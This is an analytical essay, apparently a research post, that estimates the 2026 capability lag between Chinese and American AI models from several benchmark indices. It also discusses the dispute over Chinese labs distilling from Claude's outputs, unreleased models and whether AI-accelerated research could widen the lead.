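R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, so DeepSeek's lag depends on how it is measured. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods. Counting from the release of the weaker o1-mini gives 130 days, which overstates the lag, and counting from the stronger o1 gives 34 days, which understates it. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, fits a smooth line through the leaders' scores. A straight line between the two OpenAI models reaches R1's score in late October, which puts DeepSeek about 87 days behind. The scores have margins of error of a few points and come from slightly different versions of the index, so the lag is best stated as about three months.

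R1's reasoning training took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ in total. At 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the extra 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $3.3 million, not counting experiments. DeepSeek may have begun working on reasoning before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the work could have taken longer than the 130 days between the two releases.

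Being slow to follow would have set DeepSeek back more. Since September 2024, the top score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. A lab that ignored reasoning models would therefore have fallen another 8 points behind each year, or about 3 points over 130 days.

### The lag in 2026

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

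CAISI's tests give some of the most careful estimates for 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI gives many models the same tasks and uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty. In May, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it.

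Other methods give a shorter lag for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lag of 3.4 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are private. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

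The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, and sometimes do so unintentionally when its questions end up in the training data.

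A gap of only a few percent between US and Chinese models can still be noticeable. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. Stanford HAI (2026) gives March ratings from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic was rated 1,503 and Alibaba 1,449, which is less than 4% lower. On this kind of scale, a 54-point difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time.

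Artificial Analysis's index shows how the gap changed during the year:

| 2026 | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| July | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, about 60 | 3 |
| Early December, new version of the index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the July scores from Artificial Analysis (2026). The company seems to have changed its index between April and July, but other evidence also shows the gap narrowing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap shrank from 9% in May to 6% in June.

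The American companies then moved ahead again. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese AI while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released major models. The gap between open and closed models reached 12 points. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro cut the gap to 3 points in October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

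At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private tests to its index. According to 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old version and 12th on the new one. Chinese models had already done poorly on CAISI's private coding test, so part of the 18-point gap probably existed before the change. But American companies have also released stronger models since then. The Chinese lag narrowed until July and has probably widened since, though by less than the fall in rank suggests.

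CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag is still the best recent one, but it applies to the day GLM-5.2 came out. The lag grows daily until a Chinese company releases a better model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a later figure of 93 days, but it doesn't name the compiler of the index behind that figure or the American model that K3.1 Pro matched.

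### What American labs keep to themselves

In his January talk, Tang warned against taking comfort from the success of China's open models. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says the gap with the United States "might still be widening" because most American models are closed. The measured lag shrank over the next six months, so he was probably wrong about released models in that period.

Testers can still measure a closed model by sending it questions, but they can't see how the company built it or whether the company has a better one that it hasn't released. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Including Mythos Preview widened the gap to GLM-5.2 from 19.3 to 35.8 percentage points.

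Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the real lag differs from the public one only by the difference in release delays. If American labs held their models back for three months and Chinese labs for one, the real lag would be two months longer than the public one.

Secrecy about methods could also lengthen the lag. DeepSeek was able to build R1 despite OpenAI's secrecy because reinforcement learning was well known and the answers to mathematics problems are easy to check. A paradigm that depends on an unfamiliar method, or on years of private data, would be harder to reproduce.

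### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab sends the stronger model many tasks, throws out the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model on the rest. 祁, who runs an AI business in China, says the most valuable part of the output for a programming task may be the record of how the model found the problem, ran tests and changed its plan after a failure. A lab would otherwise need expert programmers or a lot of reinforcement learning to produce such examples.

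Anthropic said in February 2026 that about 24,000 accounts it had linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion. That is far less than the trillions used in pretraining, but a lot for teaching a model to reason or act as an agent. 祁 notes that the companies have not confirmed all of Anthropic's account.

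On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

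The figures in Anthropic's February account don't fit the official's view very well. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, leaving at most about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Yet those two labs had two of the three leading open-weight models in April. The amount of distillation therefore doesn't explain which Chinese labs did best, although Anthropic could count only the activity it detected.

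Moonshot says that K3 improved because of its own architectural innovations. 佘 lists an optimiser, new attention methods and a new way of dividing the model into sub-networks, and argues that a lab can't get these by distillation. That is true of the architecture, but Moonshot could have designed the architecture itself and still used Claude's outputs in later training.

American companies have since made distillation harder, so the Chinese models released after that are a rough test of how much it matters. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro evidence that Chinese labs don't depend on distillation, because Moonshot released it after the new defences. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and Moonshot could have collected the data for it earlier. One source quoted by The Business Times also partly blamed the new defences for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5. A model trained only on data collected after the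 new defences would be a better test.

Distillation might also explain why Chinese models are stronger in some areas than others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in Arena's tests of building web pages. But in a joint British and American test of cyberattack skills, it scored 32.2% while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American models often refuse to help with attacks, so there may be few outputs to copy. However, CAISI based the result on a single test with 41 tasks, and it had earlier estimated that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was only about four months behind in cyber skills, less than its overall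 lag.

Distillation may explain much of how followers catch up. It helps a lab get a competitive model sooner, but it doesn't help the lab discover a new method that nobody has released yet.

### If AI research compounds the lead

Qi thinks the old pattern of catching up may be ending. Better American models used to help Chinese labs because they were better teachers for distillation. Now American companies are restricting distillation while relying more on the same models for their own research. He stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence that this has created a lasting difference in speed.

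Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind an American lab, and the American lab now doubles its pace, which is roughly the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic. If the Chinese lab keeps its old pace, it will be nine months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two. If the Chinese lab also doubles its pace, the lag will shrink to three months, even though the difference in capability stays the same. The lag therefore depends on whether Chinese labs can speed up their own research with somewhat weaker models, and whether they have enough chips for the extra experiments.

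### What could shorten the lag

Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so they can build on one another's work. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot each released a leading Chinese model between April and July 2026. If one has a bad year, another can keep China's lag short. But American labs can read the same papers, and 祁 says they have already adopted some of China's ideas for cutting costs.

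Researchers who move from American labs to Chinese ones can shorten the lag by bringing knowledge of what works. But Chinese researchers can also join American labs that offer them more compute.

Falling costs help followers reach an existing level of capability, but they help less with winning customers, because American companies are cutting prices too. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, about a third of what Fable 5 cost. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost only $1.04 and scored slightly higher than K3.

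The lag in capability also matters less to the many users who don't need the best model. For example, a six-month-old model may sort a company's emails well, and an open-weight model lets the company keep those emails on its own computers.

### What a short lead is worth

When Li asked who would lead a new paradigm if one emerged in 2027, Yao named OpenAI but gave no probability. OpenAI's role in the previous two paradigms supports his choice, but he knew the company from the inside and may have known less about its rivals.

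This answer is consistent with Yao's optimism about China, which depended on its labs improving other people's discoveries. DeepSeek quickly copied reasoning models, but Chinese labs have not yet taken the overall lead. On Epoch AI's index, every model that set a record from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

The commercial value of a short lead depends on the customer. If an American company stays six months ahead, it always has the better model to sell, even though Chinese labs eventually match each model. If businesses pay as much extra for the best model as Yao suggested, the extra revenue can fund the compute used to look for the next paradigm. A follower has a better chance with consumers, who notice less difference between models.

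Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, thinking mainly of consumers. The internet began in the United States, but China caught up quickly, and he said Chinese applications such as WeChat became world-leading. He regards AI as a technology, not a finished product, and expects Chinese companies to find many uses for it. He was less sure about business software because Chinese companies are less willing to pay for it.

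The comparison has limits. Anyone could build on the internet's public standards, whereas the strongest AI models belong to companies that can refuse to sell access. WeChat also grew in a market where the government blocked many American competitors. Chinese AI companies have some of the same protection, since Claude and ChatGPT are not officially available in China, but that protection won't help them win customers abroad.

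Video generation may be a better example of what Yang had in mind. 祁 ranks ByteDance's Seedance models among the best in the world, and thinks the company benefits from owning TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and a popular video editor. ByteDance can see what people like to watch and how they edit their videos, though there is no public evidence that it trained Seedance on users' videos.
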